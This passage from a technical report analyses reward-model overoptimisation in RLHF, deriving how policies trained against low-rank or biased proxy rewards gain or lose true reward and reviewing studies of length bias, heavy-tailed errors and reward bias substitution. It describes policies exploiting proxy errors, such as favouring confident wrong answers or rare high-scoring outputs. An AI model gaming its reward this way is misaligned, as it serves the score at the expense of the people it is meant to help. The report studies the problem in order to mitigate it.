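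The models' rewards also need a common scale, as in a fair test of InfoRM. Before comparing losses, researchers can multiply each model's rewards by the constant that minimises that model's loss on held-out comparisons. Before policy training, they can rescale the rewards so that their standard deviation on the reference policy's answers is the same for every model.

Weight decay needs separate tuning for each rank because of the scaling factor s. Decay on B and A acts as a nuclear-norm penalty on BA, which is the actual update divided by s. With s = 16/r, the penalty on the same update is 16 times as large at rank 64 as at rank 4 (own derivation, for ordinary weight decay rather than the AdamW variant that Steele used). Ordinary decay in LoRA pulls the model back towards the pretrained one by shrinking the update, but in full fine-tuning it shrinks the weights themselves and so pulls them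 away from the pretrained model. *Would I Lie To You?* (2024) describes a penalty that keeps a reward model's weights close to those of the fine-tuned language model it started from. Full fine-tuning with a tuned penalty of this kind is the strongest alternative to a rank limit, since it discourages the same drift without restricting the directions in which the weights can change.

Detecting small differences between ranks requires many runs. If accuracy has a standard deviation of one point across random seeds, detecting a one-point difference between two ranks with 80% probability takes about 16 runs of each, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting that the difference is one point larger at a high flip rate than at zero takes about 32 runs for each combination of rank and flip rate (own calculation). Using the same flipped labels and data order for every rank would reduce these numbers,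 because some of the random variation would cancel.

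## When the bias–variance argument survives optimisation, and when it fails

Held-out accuracy measures how well a reward model ranks answers like those in its training data, but optimisation favours the answers with the highest scores, and those scores may be the least accurate. A rank limit could therefore lower the average error without improving the policy. But in one idealised case, a reward model that correlates better with true reward always produces a better policy, no matter how strong the optimisation is.

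### Gaussian features and linear rewards

Take a single prompt, and suppose that the feature vectors h of the reference policy's answers follow a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. Let the true reward be θ·h and the proxy reward w·h. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor proportional to e^(w·h/β), a standard result that Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, calls exponential tilting. Multiplying a normal density by this factor leaves its covariance unchanged and moves its mean by

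δ = Σw/β.

The KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same covariance is ½δᵀΣ⁻¹δ. The policy's divergence K from the reference policy is therefore

K = wᵀΣw / (2β²) = σ̂² / (2β²),

where σ̂ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy. This gives 1/β = √(2K)/σ̂. The average true reward rises by θ·δ = θᵀΣw/β. The term θᵀΣw is the covariance of the two rewards, which equals ρσ*σ̂, where σ* is the standard deviation of the true reward and ρ is the correlation between the rewards, both under the reference policy. Substituting for 1/β gives

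gain in true reward = √(2K) · σ* · ρ (own derivation).

The proxy reward rises by √(2K)·σ̂, so the gains in proxy and true reward stay in a fixed ratio. If ρ is positive, true reward rises at every K and overoptimisation never occurs.

A rank limit that raises ρ from 0.6 to 0.8 increases the gain by a third at every K. At 8 nats, true reward rises by 3.2 standard deviations instead of 2.4. In the earlier example with 10,000 comparisons, ρ is about 0.96 with 16 components and 0.30 with all 4,096, so the smaller model yields about three times the gain (own calculation).

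The bias–variance argument holds here because the gain from optimisation depends on the same error as prediction does. After the best possible rescaling, the proxy does not explain a share 1 − ρ² of the true reward's variance, and lowering that share raises the gain.

In the derivation, errors in the weights account for about 91% of the policy's KL divergence when the reward model uses all 4,096 components, compared with 4% when it uses 16 (own calculation). The movements caused by these errors use up KL but do not lower the true reward on average. Dropping components does not lower it either, because principal components are uncorrelated and the policy therefore leaves the dropped ones where they were. The only loss is the reward that could have been gained from them.

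### Best-of-n with independent errors

Best-of-n gives nearly the same result. Let the proxy be U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is an independent normal error, and measure each from its mean. Among answers with proxy score U, the average true reward is ρ²U. The highest of n draws of U is on average m_n standard deviations above the mean, where m_n is 1.77 for n = 16 and 2.34 for n = 64. Since U has a standard deviation of σ*/ρ, the gain in true reward is

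m_n · σ* · ρ (own derivation).

With n = 16, raising ρ from 0.6 to 0.8 increases the gain from 1.06 to 1.41 standard deviations. Best-of-16 has a KL divergence of 1.8 nats. At that divergence, the formula for the tilted policy gives √(2K) = 1.92, so best-of-16 achieves about 92% of that policy's gain.

Independence matters more than normality here. The tilting factor e^(U/β) equals e^(V/β) · e^(X/β), and when V and X are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of V. At a given β, the policy's true reward therefore rises exactly as much as it would with a perfect proxy, and the error only adds to the KL divergence (own derivation).

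### When more of a good thing stops helping

Suppose the true reward is x − 0.1x², where x is a feature such as the amount of detail, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. More detail helps at first but eventually becomes tedious. If the reward model is linear with a slope of 1, the policy shifts the mean of x by s = √(2K), and the average true reward changes by s − 0.1s². This gain peaks at 2.5 when K = 12.5 nats and returns to zero at K = 50 nats, while the proxy reward keeps rising (own derivation).

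The usual tests would hardly detect the problem. Under the reference policy, the correlation between proxy and true reward is 0.99, and the linear model leaves only 2% of the true reward's variance unexplained. Only about one reference answer in 3.5 million lies beyond x = 5, where the true reward starts to fall. More labels on reference answers would make the estimate of the slope more precise, but the slope is already right.

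Adding x² as a second feature would fix the model in this example. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error of the x² weight would be about 10% of its true value. Developers would still have to assume that the curve keeps the same shape far outside their data.

A rank limit can make true reward start to decline earlier, because it concentrates the policy's movement on fewer features. Suppose there are four independent features, and each adds x − 0.1x² to the true reward, where x is the feature's value. A full-rank reward model rewards all four features, while a rank-one model rewards only the first.

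| KL divergence (nats) | True gain, one feature rewarded | True gain, four features rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| 12.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 50 | 0 | 10 |
| 100 | −5.9 | 8.3 |
| 200 | −20 | 0 |

With m such features, true reward peaks at a divergence of 12.5 × m nats (own derivation). Spreading the same divergence over more features moves each one less, so none gets as far past its best value.

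Limits based on principal components have a further disadvantage, because they keep the features that vary most, and these take the least KL divergence to shift by a given amount. Moving a feature's mean by δ takes δ²/(2σ²) nats, where σ is its standard deviation. Making answers 300 words longer takes 0.5 nats if the standard deviation of their lengths is 300 words, and 4.5 nats if it is 100. If answers become worse beyond a fixed length, the policy reaches that length at a smaller KL divergence when lengths vary widely.

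### Heavy-tailed errors

Some reward models may make very large errors on a few answers. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, where the probability of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x.

Their first theorem shows that for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, there are distributions arbitrarily close to it in KL divergence with arbitrarily high means. The proof raises the probability of values above a threshold t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the mean, and the divergence shrinks to zero as t grows.

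For example, suppose the probability of an error above x is x⁻³ for x ≥ 1. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. A policy that makes them occur once in 200 answers raises the average proxy reward by about 7.5 and has a KL divergence of 0.07 nats. If the policy instead makes errors above 100,000 more frequent, the same gain requires about 0.001 nats. If the error were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, 0.07 nats would allow a gain of only about 0.33 (own calculation).

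True reward hardly changes under such a policy, because 199 answers in 200 are ordinary. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true reward is light-tailed, its average under the policy approaches its average under the reference policy as the KL divergence between them goes to zero. A policy can therefore get a very high proxy score with almost no KL penalty and no real improvement, so the penalty alone doesn't guarantee a good policy.

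These are existence results. The researchers point out that the bad policies are one of many families of high-scoring policies, and that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) calls for similar caution. It proves that any amount of misspecification permits some catastrophic proxy, but describes the proxy in its proof as "not particularly natural".

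The result is more definite when answers are selected by their proxy score. If the error is independent of true reward and its tail is sufficiently heavy compared with that of true reward, the average true reward of answers scoring above t falls back to the reference average as t grows. This happens because a very high score most likely comes from one extreme error rather than from a combination of quality and a moderate error. If instead the error has a tail lighter than any exponential and true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward of these answers grows without limit.

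By a parallel theorem for KL-penalised training, true reward can grow without limit as β goes to zero if the errors are independent and normally distributed. The theorem is stated for all independent, light-tailed errors, which is too broad. If the error has an exponential tail, the objective has no maximum once β is small enough, so there is no best policy (own derivation).

Independence is harder to justify than light tails. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true reward V is standard normal, the proxy is exact when V is outside the range from −1 to 1, and the error inside that range has variance 4. The average true reward of the highest-scoring answers tends to 1, not 0 as they state, because among answers inside that range with large errors, those with V close to 1 need a slightly smaller error to reach the threshold (own calculation). The example still shows that true reward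 can stop improving even when errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality.

The researchers also tested two open reward models. Scores from the 7-billion-parameter Starling model on 16,000 texts generated by a Llama chat model looked approximately normal, as did scores from a 1.4-billion-parameter model on random tokens. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring text found little to exploit. Using the best result in 1% of answers would take about 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. These tests measured rewards rather than errors, and the search covered a tiny part of all possible text. Because experiments find overoptimisation, the researchers suspect that errors depend on true reward.

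Whether a rank limit helps with heavy tails depends on which features it keeps. For example, a feature might equal 100 in one of 1,000 answers and 0 in the rest, perhaps as a sign of garbled text. Its variance would be about 10, so principal component analysis would rank it above independent features with a variance of 1. Yet only about 20 of 10,000 comparisons would contain it in exactly one answer, so the reward for having it would have a standard error of about 0.45. A policy could increase its frequency from 0.1% to 5% with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats, which would move the feature's mean almost three times as far, in standard deviations, as the Gaussian formula allows (own calculation). Removing this feature would protect the policy, but a rank limit based on variance would keep it.

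Capping the reward is a more direct protection. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart but can introduce other errors where large true rewards matter, as in stock trading.

### Qualities that compete for space

In the Gaussian case, the policy did not change the components that the low-rank reward model dropped. This no longer holds if the policy can improve the rewarded components only by making the dropped ones worse.

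Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a world with L attributes that people value and a proxy that includes only J < L of them. Raising any attribute increases utility but uses more of a limited resource. If optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum, because otherwise the optimiser could reduce that attribute further and use the freed resource to raise one that the proxy rewards.

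The final state may still be better than the starting point. A second theorem gives conditions under which optimising any incomplete proxy eventually reduces utility below any chosen level. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must lead to an impossible or undesirable state, and at least one attribute missing from the proxy must be able to fall far enough. One sufficient set of conditions includes diminishing returns, where the utility gained per unit of resource falls towards zero as each attribute grows.

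Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the system starts with values of 1, 1, 7 and 7, and the proxy rewards only the first two. As the optimiser moves resources equally from the last two to the first two, utility rises from 16 to 20, when all four equal 5, then falls to 14.1, when the last two reach zero (own calculation, with starting values chosen for illustration). The loss in this example is limited because lowering an attribute below zero frees no resources.

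If this competition already shows up in the reference policy's answers, the Gaussian formula accounts for it through a lower or negative ρ. The formula misses competition that starts only after optimisation. Suppose an answer has room for ten sentences, and the reference policy writes on average three reassuring ones and three that state facts, leaving four empty. Each reassurance is worth 0.2 and each fact is worth 1. A rank-one model rewards only reassurance. As the policy adds reassurance, true reward rises from 3.6 to 4.4, at which point the answer is full. Each further reassurance then replaces a fact, and true reward falls to 2 when no facts remain (own example).

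As in the earlier example with length and accuracy, principal component analysis could easily keep the wrong feature here. Suppose the number of reassurances has a standard deviation of 1, while 99% of answers contain exactly three facts and the rest contain two or four. Reassurance then varies much more than factual content, and its correlation with true reward is 0.89, even though a fact adds five times as much reward as a reassurance. An ordinary two-feature head could learn the value of facts from 10,000 comparisons with a standard error of only about 0.14 (own calculation). Principal component analysis is especially likely to discard qualities that almost every reference answer has, such as correct grammar, because they hardly vary.

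Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest instead choosing the attributes with the highest utility per unit of resource. If the proxy contains these attributes and the optimiser doesn't waste resources, sufficiently small improvements in the proxy also improve true utility. Variance in the reference policy's answers doesn't indicate an attribute's utility per unit of resource.

They also propose two remedies. One is to hold the attributes missing from the proxy at their current values, so that gains in the proxy equal gains in utility. A KL penalty does this only crudely, because it limits how much the answers change rather than which qualities change. The other remedy is to update the proxy as optimisation proceeds. For a low-rank reward model, this would mean collecting comparisons on the new policy's answers and recalculating the components. In the example, the number of facts would start to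 vary once the policy began to remove them, so the recalculated components could capture it (own reasoning).

### Rare answers and unfamiliar ones

A reward model can be accurate on average and still give the highest score to a bad answer that it rarely sees. Gans writes the proxy as a mixture of true quality q and a spurious feature s:

r = αq + (1 − α)s.

Exponential tilting then multiplies the probability of each quality level q by e^(αq/β) and by a second factor, the average of e^((1−α)s/β) among reference answers of that quality. If s is independent of q, the second factor is the same at every level and cancels out, so the spurious feature does no harm apart from using up KL divergence. If s tends to be high when q is low, the second factor is larger for bad answers and can outweigh the first when β is small. The relation between s and q can also change between the reward training data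 and users' prompts.

He illustrates this with three possible answers:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| True quality | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Spurious feature | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Proxy reward (α = 0.6) | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

Average quality under the reference policy is 0.743, and the correlation between proxy and quality is 0.88. As β falls, quality first rises to about 0.86 at 0.6 nats, because the policy gives the first answer more often relative to the second. Quality returns to its starting value by 1.1 nats, and in the limit the policy always gives the third answer, whose quality is 0.4. The correlation and intermediate values are this report's calculations.

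*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) contains a similar worked example with five outputs, a to e, and two proxies with different flaws.

| Output | Reference probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

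The reference policy's average true reward is 0.3085. With proxy A, KL-regularised optimisation raises it to about 0.67 before it falls to 0.40 at the strongest setting tested. Under best-of-n, true reward reaches 0.68 at n = 8, but it is below its starting value from n = 87 onwards and tends to 0.1 as n grows (these values of n were calculated for this report). With proxy B, true reward declines from the start under both methods because the proxy overrates the most common output.

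Ordinary testing would catch proxy B, whose correlation with true reward is −0.43, but not proxy A, whose correlation is 0.93. If people's preferences always matched true reward, proxy A would rank 94% of pairs of different outputs correctly (own calculation). Developers who looked only at average accuracy would miss its flaw even with a large held-out set.

Wahi also tests a policy that can change the output distribution only along one fixed direction and by a limited amount. With proxy A, this policy keeps a true reward of 0.60 at its largest budget, but with proxy B its true reward falls to 0.04. Restricting the policy thus helps against errors that are hard to reach but not against errors on common outputs.

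Limiting KL divergence from the reference policy to K nats gives a weak general guarantee. If the proxy's error always lies within a range of width M, optimisation can change its average by at most M√(K/2). This is a tenth of the range at 0.02 nats and the whole range at 2 nats, where the bound no longer rules anything out (own calculation). A policy closer to the reference can have a larger proxy error than one further away. In another of Wahi's examples, a policy 0.013 nats from the reference, shifted towards the output that the proxy overrates, has a larger error than one 0.28 nats from the reference, shifted away from that output.

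Unfamiliar combinations of features are a particular problem for low-rank models. Suppose detail and accuracy each have a standard deviation of 1 in reference answers, with a correlation of 0.98. The first principal component is then essentially their sum. Raising both by 1 is a shift of about 0.5 nats from the reference distribution, while raising detail alone by 2 is a shift of about 50. Both changes add the same amount to the component, so a rank-one model that uses only this component scores them equally (own calculation).

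The exact KL-regularised optimum would include the change that requires less KL divergence. A trained policy may not reach that optimum, and if it learns to add detail without accuracy, only the KL penalty counts against this. The HH-RLHF policies often diverged by tens of nats under a very weak penalty, so training could produce a divergence of 50 nats.

### What a coarser reward model gains and loses

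Ignoring differences between outputs can also prevent true reward from falling during optimisation. Suppose a coarser model scores a and b correctly but can't distinguish Wahi's outputs c, d and e, and gives all three their average true reward under the reference policy, 0.79. KL-regularised optimisation then favours these three outputs but keeps them in their original proportions, because their scores are equal. Best-of-n does the same if it breaks ties at random. True reward rises to 0.79 and never declines, whereas under proxy A it eventually falls to 0.1 (own calculation).

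This follows from a more general rule. If every group of indistinguishable answers has a score equal to its average true reward under the reference policy, and optimisation preserves the proportions within each group, then the policy's average proxy reward equals its average true reward, so raising the proxy can't lower true reward (own derivation). At worst, the coarser model misses a possible gain, such as the difference between 0.79 and the 0.9 available from c alone.

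Label noise makes this protection valuable. Out of 1,000 comparisons, only about ten would include output e. A model that scores each output separately would have a standard error of about 0.6 on e's score and would rank e above c about one time in ten. The merged group's score would have a standard error of about 0.1, because about 320 comparisons would compare it with a or b (own calculation). The bias–variance argument is strongest here because merging removes the kind of random error that strong optimisation would exploit.

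Both conditions can fail in a real reward model. A linear head usually can't give every group its correct average, as the example of tedious detail showed. Training can also change the proportions within a group, since a network that learns to produce c more often may learn to produce d as well. Real-valued features rarely coincide, so the protection would apply only approximately. Variance also doesn't show which answers a limit should merge.

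Information theory suggests another limit on what compression can achieve. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a proxy must reveal about true reward for a highly capable agent to optimise it safely. They derive a minimum,

I(true reward; proxy) ≥ D / p,

where p is the highest expected probability with which an agent can bring about any particular outcome, and D is a KL divergence that grows as the required level of reward rises above what an arbitrary objective would achieve. If the required level is 0.5, the arbitrary objective's level (its average plus half a standard deviation) is 0.01, and p is one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits (own calculation). The 160,800 labels in HH-RLHF can supply at most 160,800 bits.

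That comparison overstates the problem for language models. The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so the agent can't infer one reward from another. A second version allows perfect generalisation within known groups of outcomes, but none between groups. A reward model starts from a pretrained network that already contains information about what people value, and can apply what it learns from one example to many answers.

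The result is still a reason not to treat compression as a benefit in itself. Once training has fixed the model's information about true reward, discarding part of it can't add any. Compression can help by removing noise that would otherwise mislead the policy, but it can't supply preferences missing from the labels and pretraining. The theorem doesn't set a minimum for InfoRM's penalty, which limits information about individual answers instead.

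More encouragingly, Marklund and colleagues also prove that, however small the limit on how many bits a proxy may carry about true reward, some proxy within that limit improves on an uninformed policy if optimisation is weak enough. This requires that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value. The proof doesn't establish how much optimisation a particular reward model can withstand, so developers have to measure that.

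## What happens when regularised rewards are optimised

Miao and colleagues' simulation and Wu's best-of-64 test both used a gold reward model to judge quality. They followed the design of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained smaller proxy models on a gold model's labels, optimised policies against each proxy and recorded the proxy and gold scores.

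### The gold-score curves

With d = √KL, the researchers described the gain in gold score by two formulas:

best-of-n: R = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·log d).

Each reward model has its own fitted α and β, where β is not the KL coefficient. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises, and β sets how soon it starts to fall. Under the best-of-n formula, the gain in gold score returns to zero at four times the KL divergence of the peak. Under the reinforcement learning formula, it returns to zero at about 7.4 times (own derivation). Reinforcement learning also needed more KL divergence than best-of-n to improve the gold score.

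The Gaussian case in the previous section corresponds to β = 0, where the gain grows with √KL without limit. The example in which extra detail becomes tedious gives exactly the best-of-n curve, with α = √2 and β = 0.2 (own derivation). More labels would not have helped in that example, so it is impossible to tell from the curve's shape alone whether a policy overoptimised because data were scarce or because the reward model could not represent the true reward.

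Proxies trained on more comparisons reached higher gold scores, as one would expect if variance were part of the cause of overoptimisation. Larger proxies also did better, although they have more capacity to fit errors. This counts against the simple idea that less capacity means less overoptimisation, but the gold model's labels were noiseless, so the proxies had no wrong labels to memorise.

A KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence without measurably improving the gold score. Larger policies gained less from optimisation, but their gold scores peaked at about the same divergence.

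*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. Correcting for length didn't reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Because a DPO policy is also its own reward model, this is a hint that restricting a reward model's capacity could increase length bias.

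Papers that propose regularised reward models report better results under optimisation. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, the ordinary Bradley–Terry model had the highest proxy scores of three models and the lowest gold scores, with up to 405 answers per prompt. All three models used LoRA, so the comparison does not show whether low rank helps. *APLOT* (2025), which adapts the required margin to each pair, reports that on 300 prompts unlike the training data, the gold score rose steadily over the whole range tested.

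### Training with a third of the labels wrong

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much reward a given number of comparisons can support. Their theory treats the true rewards of all possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and a share p of those suits any given prompt. The policy knows nothing about the rest. The best of m independent draws lies about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean, and a budget of K nats allows a gain of at most √(2K) standard deviations. Together these limits give

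gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Beyond roughly log(pM) nats, further optimisation has nothing to gain. The same ceiling applies to noisy labels.

To test this, a gold model with 70 billion parameters judged 300 pairs of answers to each of 1,000 prompts. The researchers trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then used each proxy to select among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold score. For the smallest proxy, they fitted four curves to ten training sizes:

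| Labels | a + b√(log M) | a + b log M | a + b√M | a + bM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noiseless | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| Noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |

The entries are R² values, the share of variation each curve explains. They rule out growth proportional to M or √M but barely distinguish the proposed law from a plain logarithm.

In the noisy version, the researchers drew each label from the Bradley–Terry model, which made 33.6% of the 300,000 labels contradict the gold model's ranking. The trend persisted, with R² between 0.947 and 0.963 across the tests. Under noise, their theorem guarantees the same growth only with more comparisons, and they suggest that real reward models also need extra data for the noise to average out. The theorem is too loose to show how much extra. At about this noise level and 300,000 comparisons, the proof's allowance for ranking errors exceeds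 1,000 standard deviations of true reward (own calculation).

These wrong labels fall mostly on close pairs, where the Bradley–Terry loss already allows for them. Unlike random errors, they don't bias the fitted margins towards zero. The experiment therefore tests the effect of errors on close pairs, which are less serious than the one-third error rate suggests.

The results support variance as one cause of overoptimisation, since the achievable gold score rose with the amount of data. But it also rose when every label was correct, so label noise can't be the whole explanation. Larger datasets also meant more training updates and more prompts. Each update used 600 comparisons and each model made one pass through its data, so the smallest dataset gave one update on two prompts and the largest gave 500 updates on 1,000 prompts. Undertrained models and narrow coverage of topics could account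 for much of the difference. Aouad and colleagues also report how well the curves fit, but not how much the noise lowered the gold reward.

### Why held-out accuracy is a poor guide

Best-of-64 picks an answer from the top 5% of proxy scores 96% of the time. In a test that pairs answers at random, only one pair in 400 has both answers in that top 5% (own calculation), so a reward model could rank those pairs badly with almost no effect on its accuracy. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) shows that errors among high-reward answers become exponentially more harmful than errors among poor ones. In its simulations, a proxy that was wrong about high-reward answers looked acceptable at small KL divergences, but the win rate collapsed at larger ones.

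A reward model's accuracy partly predicts the success of a policy optimised against it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise and optimised a policy against each. The rank correlation between accuracy and the policy's success was 0.75 under best-of-n and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. However, some reward models of similar accuracy led to very different policies.

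Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines reward variance as the variance of the proxy reward over the policy's own answers to a prompt. Reinforcement learning makes answers with above-average scores more likely. If all the likely answers score nearly the same, the objective is almost flat and the policy hardly changes. The paper proves that the time needed to raise either the average proxy reward or the average true reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3.

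The paper's second theorem compares a reward model that ranks every pair correctly with one that ranks almost none correctly. Training on the accurate model can take arbitrarily long to raise true reward by a given amount, while training on the inaccurate one does so quickly because that model gives a high score to one good answer. Scale alone can also slow training. If developers multiply the true reward by 0.01, the ranking stays perfect, but training with very small steps and no KL penalty takes 100 times as long (own derivation).

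Dividing rewards by their standard deviation corrects for scale but doesn't help a reward model distinguish between answers. Suppose a reward model separates fluent answers from garbled ones but scores all fluent answers about equally. Training on its rewards will improve a policy that often writes garbled text, but not one that is always fluent. For the fluent policy, rescaling would mostly magnify the reward model's errors. Razin and colleagues prove that the best reward model can differ from one policy to another for this reason. In their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, a proxy with high reward variance could lead to better performance than the true reward.

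Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a reward model can do well in a best-of-n test and still train a policy slowly.

### Whether a rank limit reduces the spread

A rank limit usually reduces the spread of rewards, but its effect on training depends on which part of the spread it removes. In the earlier example with 10,000 comparisons, the predicted margins have a standard deviation of 1.34 with all 4,096 components and 0.41 with 16. Nearly all the lost spread is estimation error. The covariance between predicted and true margins, which determines how fast a small training step raises true reward in the Gaussian case, falls only from 0.164 to 0.158. A policy trained on the 16-component reward would therefore gain true reward about 4% more slowly per step at the same learning rate. If the developers rescaled both rewards to the same standard deviation, it would gain true reward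 about three times as fast as a policy trained on the full reward (own calculation).

If the signal instead lies in components 1,000 to 1,100, the 16-component model has a spread of 0.08, all of it noise, and rescaling would only train the policy on that noise faster.

The data used to compute the components also matters, because reward variance measures only differences between answers to the same prompt. Components computed from the features of all answers may mostly describe the topic, which all answers to a prompt share. Components of the differences between paired answers, which Luo and colleagues used, avoid this problem (own reasoning).

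A rank limit that excludes no reward functions, such as one on a learned projection to a single reward, doesn't reduce the spread of rewards. The effect of low-rank adapters is harder to predict because their rank also affects how quickly rewards grow during training.

### Removing a chosen direction

A rank limit based on variance discards many directions without regard to what they represent. Developers can also discard a single direction because they know what it represents. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, do this to finished reward models. To find a direction for length, they used correct answers to maths questions in a concise version, averaging 171 words, and a padded one, averaging 477. They subtracted the average hidden state of the concise answers from that of the padded ones and scaled the result to a unit vector p. They then replaced each hidden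 state h with

h′ = h − a(p·h)p,

where a = 1 removes the direction completely. With a linear head, this is the same as replacing the weights w by w − (w·p)p (own algebra).

Such a projection keeps 4,095 of 4,096 dimensions, so it has almost no effect on random errors in the other weights. It can address a bias that all annotators share, which a rank limit cannot detect, but the developers must name the bias and supply examples of it.

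The researchers tested five reward models, four of them recent and close to the state of the art. The oldest preferred long answers, while several newer ones preferred concise wrong answers to long correct ones, probably because their developers had overcorrected. Adding an expression of uncertainty to the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average. All five models favoured particular positions in a list of options. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that a model could otherwise judge correctly, the model preferred the user's answer 24 to 63% of the time.

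Projection reduced the length and uncertainty biases, and reduced the position bias in some of the models. In the oldest model, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, whether the researchers removed only the length direction or all the targeted directions together. They describe this as no significant degradation, but their test allowed a loss of up to five points, which is about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard.

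A single direction can contain useful information as well as bias. The researchers measured how well each model's preferred statement of confidence (low, medium or high) correlated with whether it chose the correct answer. Removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, where removing only half of the projection left it unchanged. Projection also couldn't reduce harmful agreement with users without reducing helpful agreement or causing some other loss. The reward models apparently represent both kinds of agreement along much the same direction, so no choice of direction would separate them.

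The projections also narrowed the average gap between the rewards of chosen and rejected answers. This may be because they removed spurious differences, as the researchers suggest, but the smaller gap also means a policy trained with the same settings could learn more slowly.

### Where optimisation goes after a correction

Lamparth and colleagues, a group that overlaps with Fein and colleagues, trained a policy on a corrected reward. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against one of the five reward models and subtracted a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from its score. They ran each setting with four random seeds.

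| Penalty per 100 tokens | Answer length (tokens) | Stated confidence | Correct on open questions | Correct on multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 | 0.80 | 56% | 61% |
| 4 | 188 | 0.82 | 52% | 61% |
| 8 | 170 | 0.84 | 41% | 62% |

Without a penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the level of the untrained model, so the penalty caused the damage. The researchers call this reward bias substitution. They argue that the penalty discourages hedging, which reward models already score lower, and so redirects optimisation from length to confidence. The timing fits this account, but confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy on open questions fell by 15, so the penalty may also have harmed accuracy more directly. The researchers didn't measure whether the policy learned to exploit the reward model's bias towards confidence. The 95% interval for accuracy at the highest penalty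 is 29% to 52%.

Their mathematical result shows that a reward model's scores on a fixed test set don't determine whether correcting the reward will improve the optimised policy. Suppose the reward is the sum of length, confidence and quality, only quality matters, and the reference policy's answers are normally distributed. Removing length from the reward changes the average quality of the optimised policy's answers by −c/β, where c is the covariance of length and quality in the reference answers and β is the KL coefficient. The correction therefore lowers quality if longer answers tend to be better and raises it if they tend to be worse. These two cases differ only in the reference policy, so a fixed test set gives the same scores in both, even when the testers know the true reward of every answer in it.

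We can learn less from the theorem about whether optimisation pressure moves from one bias to another, because its definition of substitution includes any change in a second spurious feature when true reward doesn't improve. In the proof's example of harmful substitution, confidence falls because it is correlated with length. The second feature is more likely to increase when developers hold the KL divergence constant instead of β. With three uncorrelated features of equal weight, removing one then makes the policy move the other two 22% further (own derivation). If one of those two is quality, part of the extra movement is beneficial.

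A second experiment used best-of-64 to test two length corrections on all five reward models. One, a published calibration method, fits a curve to reward against length across all prompts and subtracts it from the reward. On AlpacaEval prompts, it cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt, and among those answers the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. The correction improved answer quality for two models, worsened it for two and left it about the same for one.

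Projection did better. It reduced the correlation within prompts to 0.04, and the win rate improved for four of the five models, to between 51.5% and 54.4%, but fell to 46.2% for the fifth. Average accuracy on maths problems rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but only because the oldest model improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. The average of the other four didn't improve (own arithmetic).

The paper also surveyed 30 published corrections for bias in preference learning. None reported both the change in true reward and the changes in other spurious features after optimisation.

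### Inferences for low-rank rewards

None of these experiments varied the rank of a reward model. Aouad and colleagues trained all the parameters, and the only adapters in the length-penalty experiment were in the policy. The results are relevant to low-rank rewards only through the mechanisms the experiments tested.

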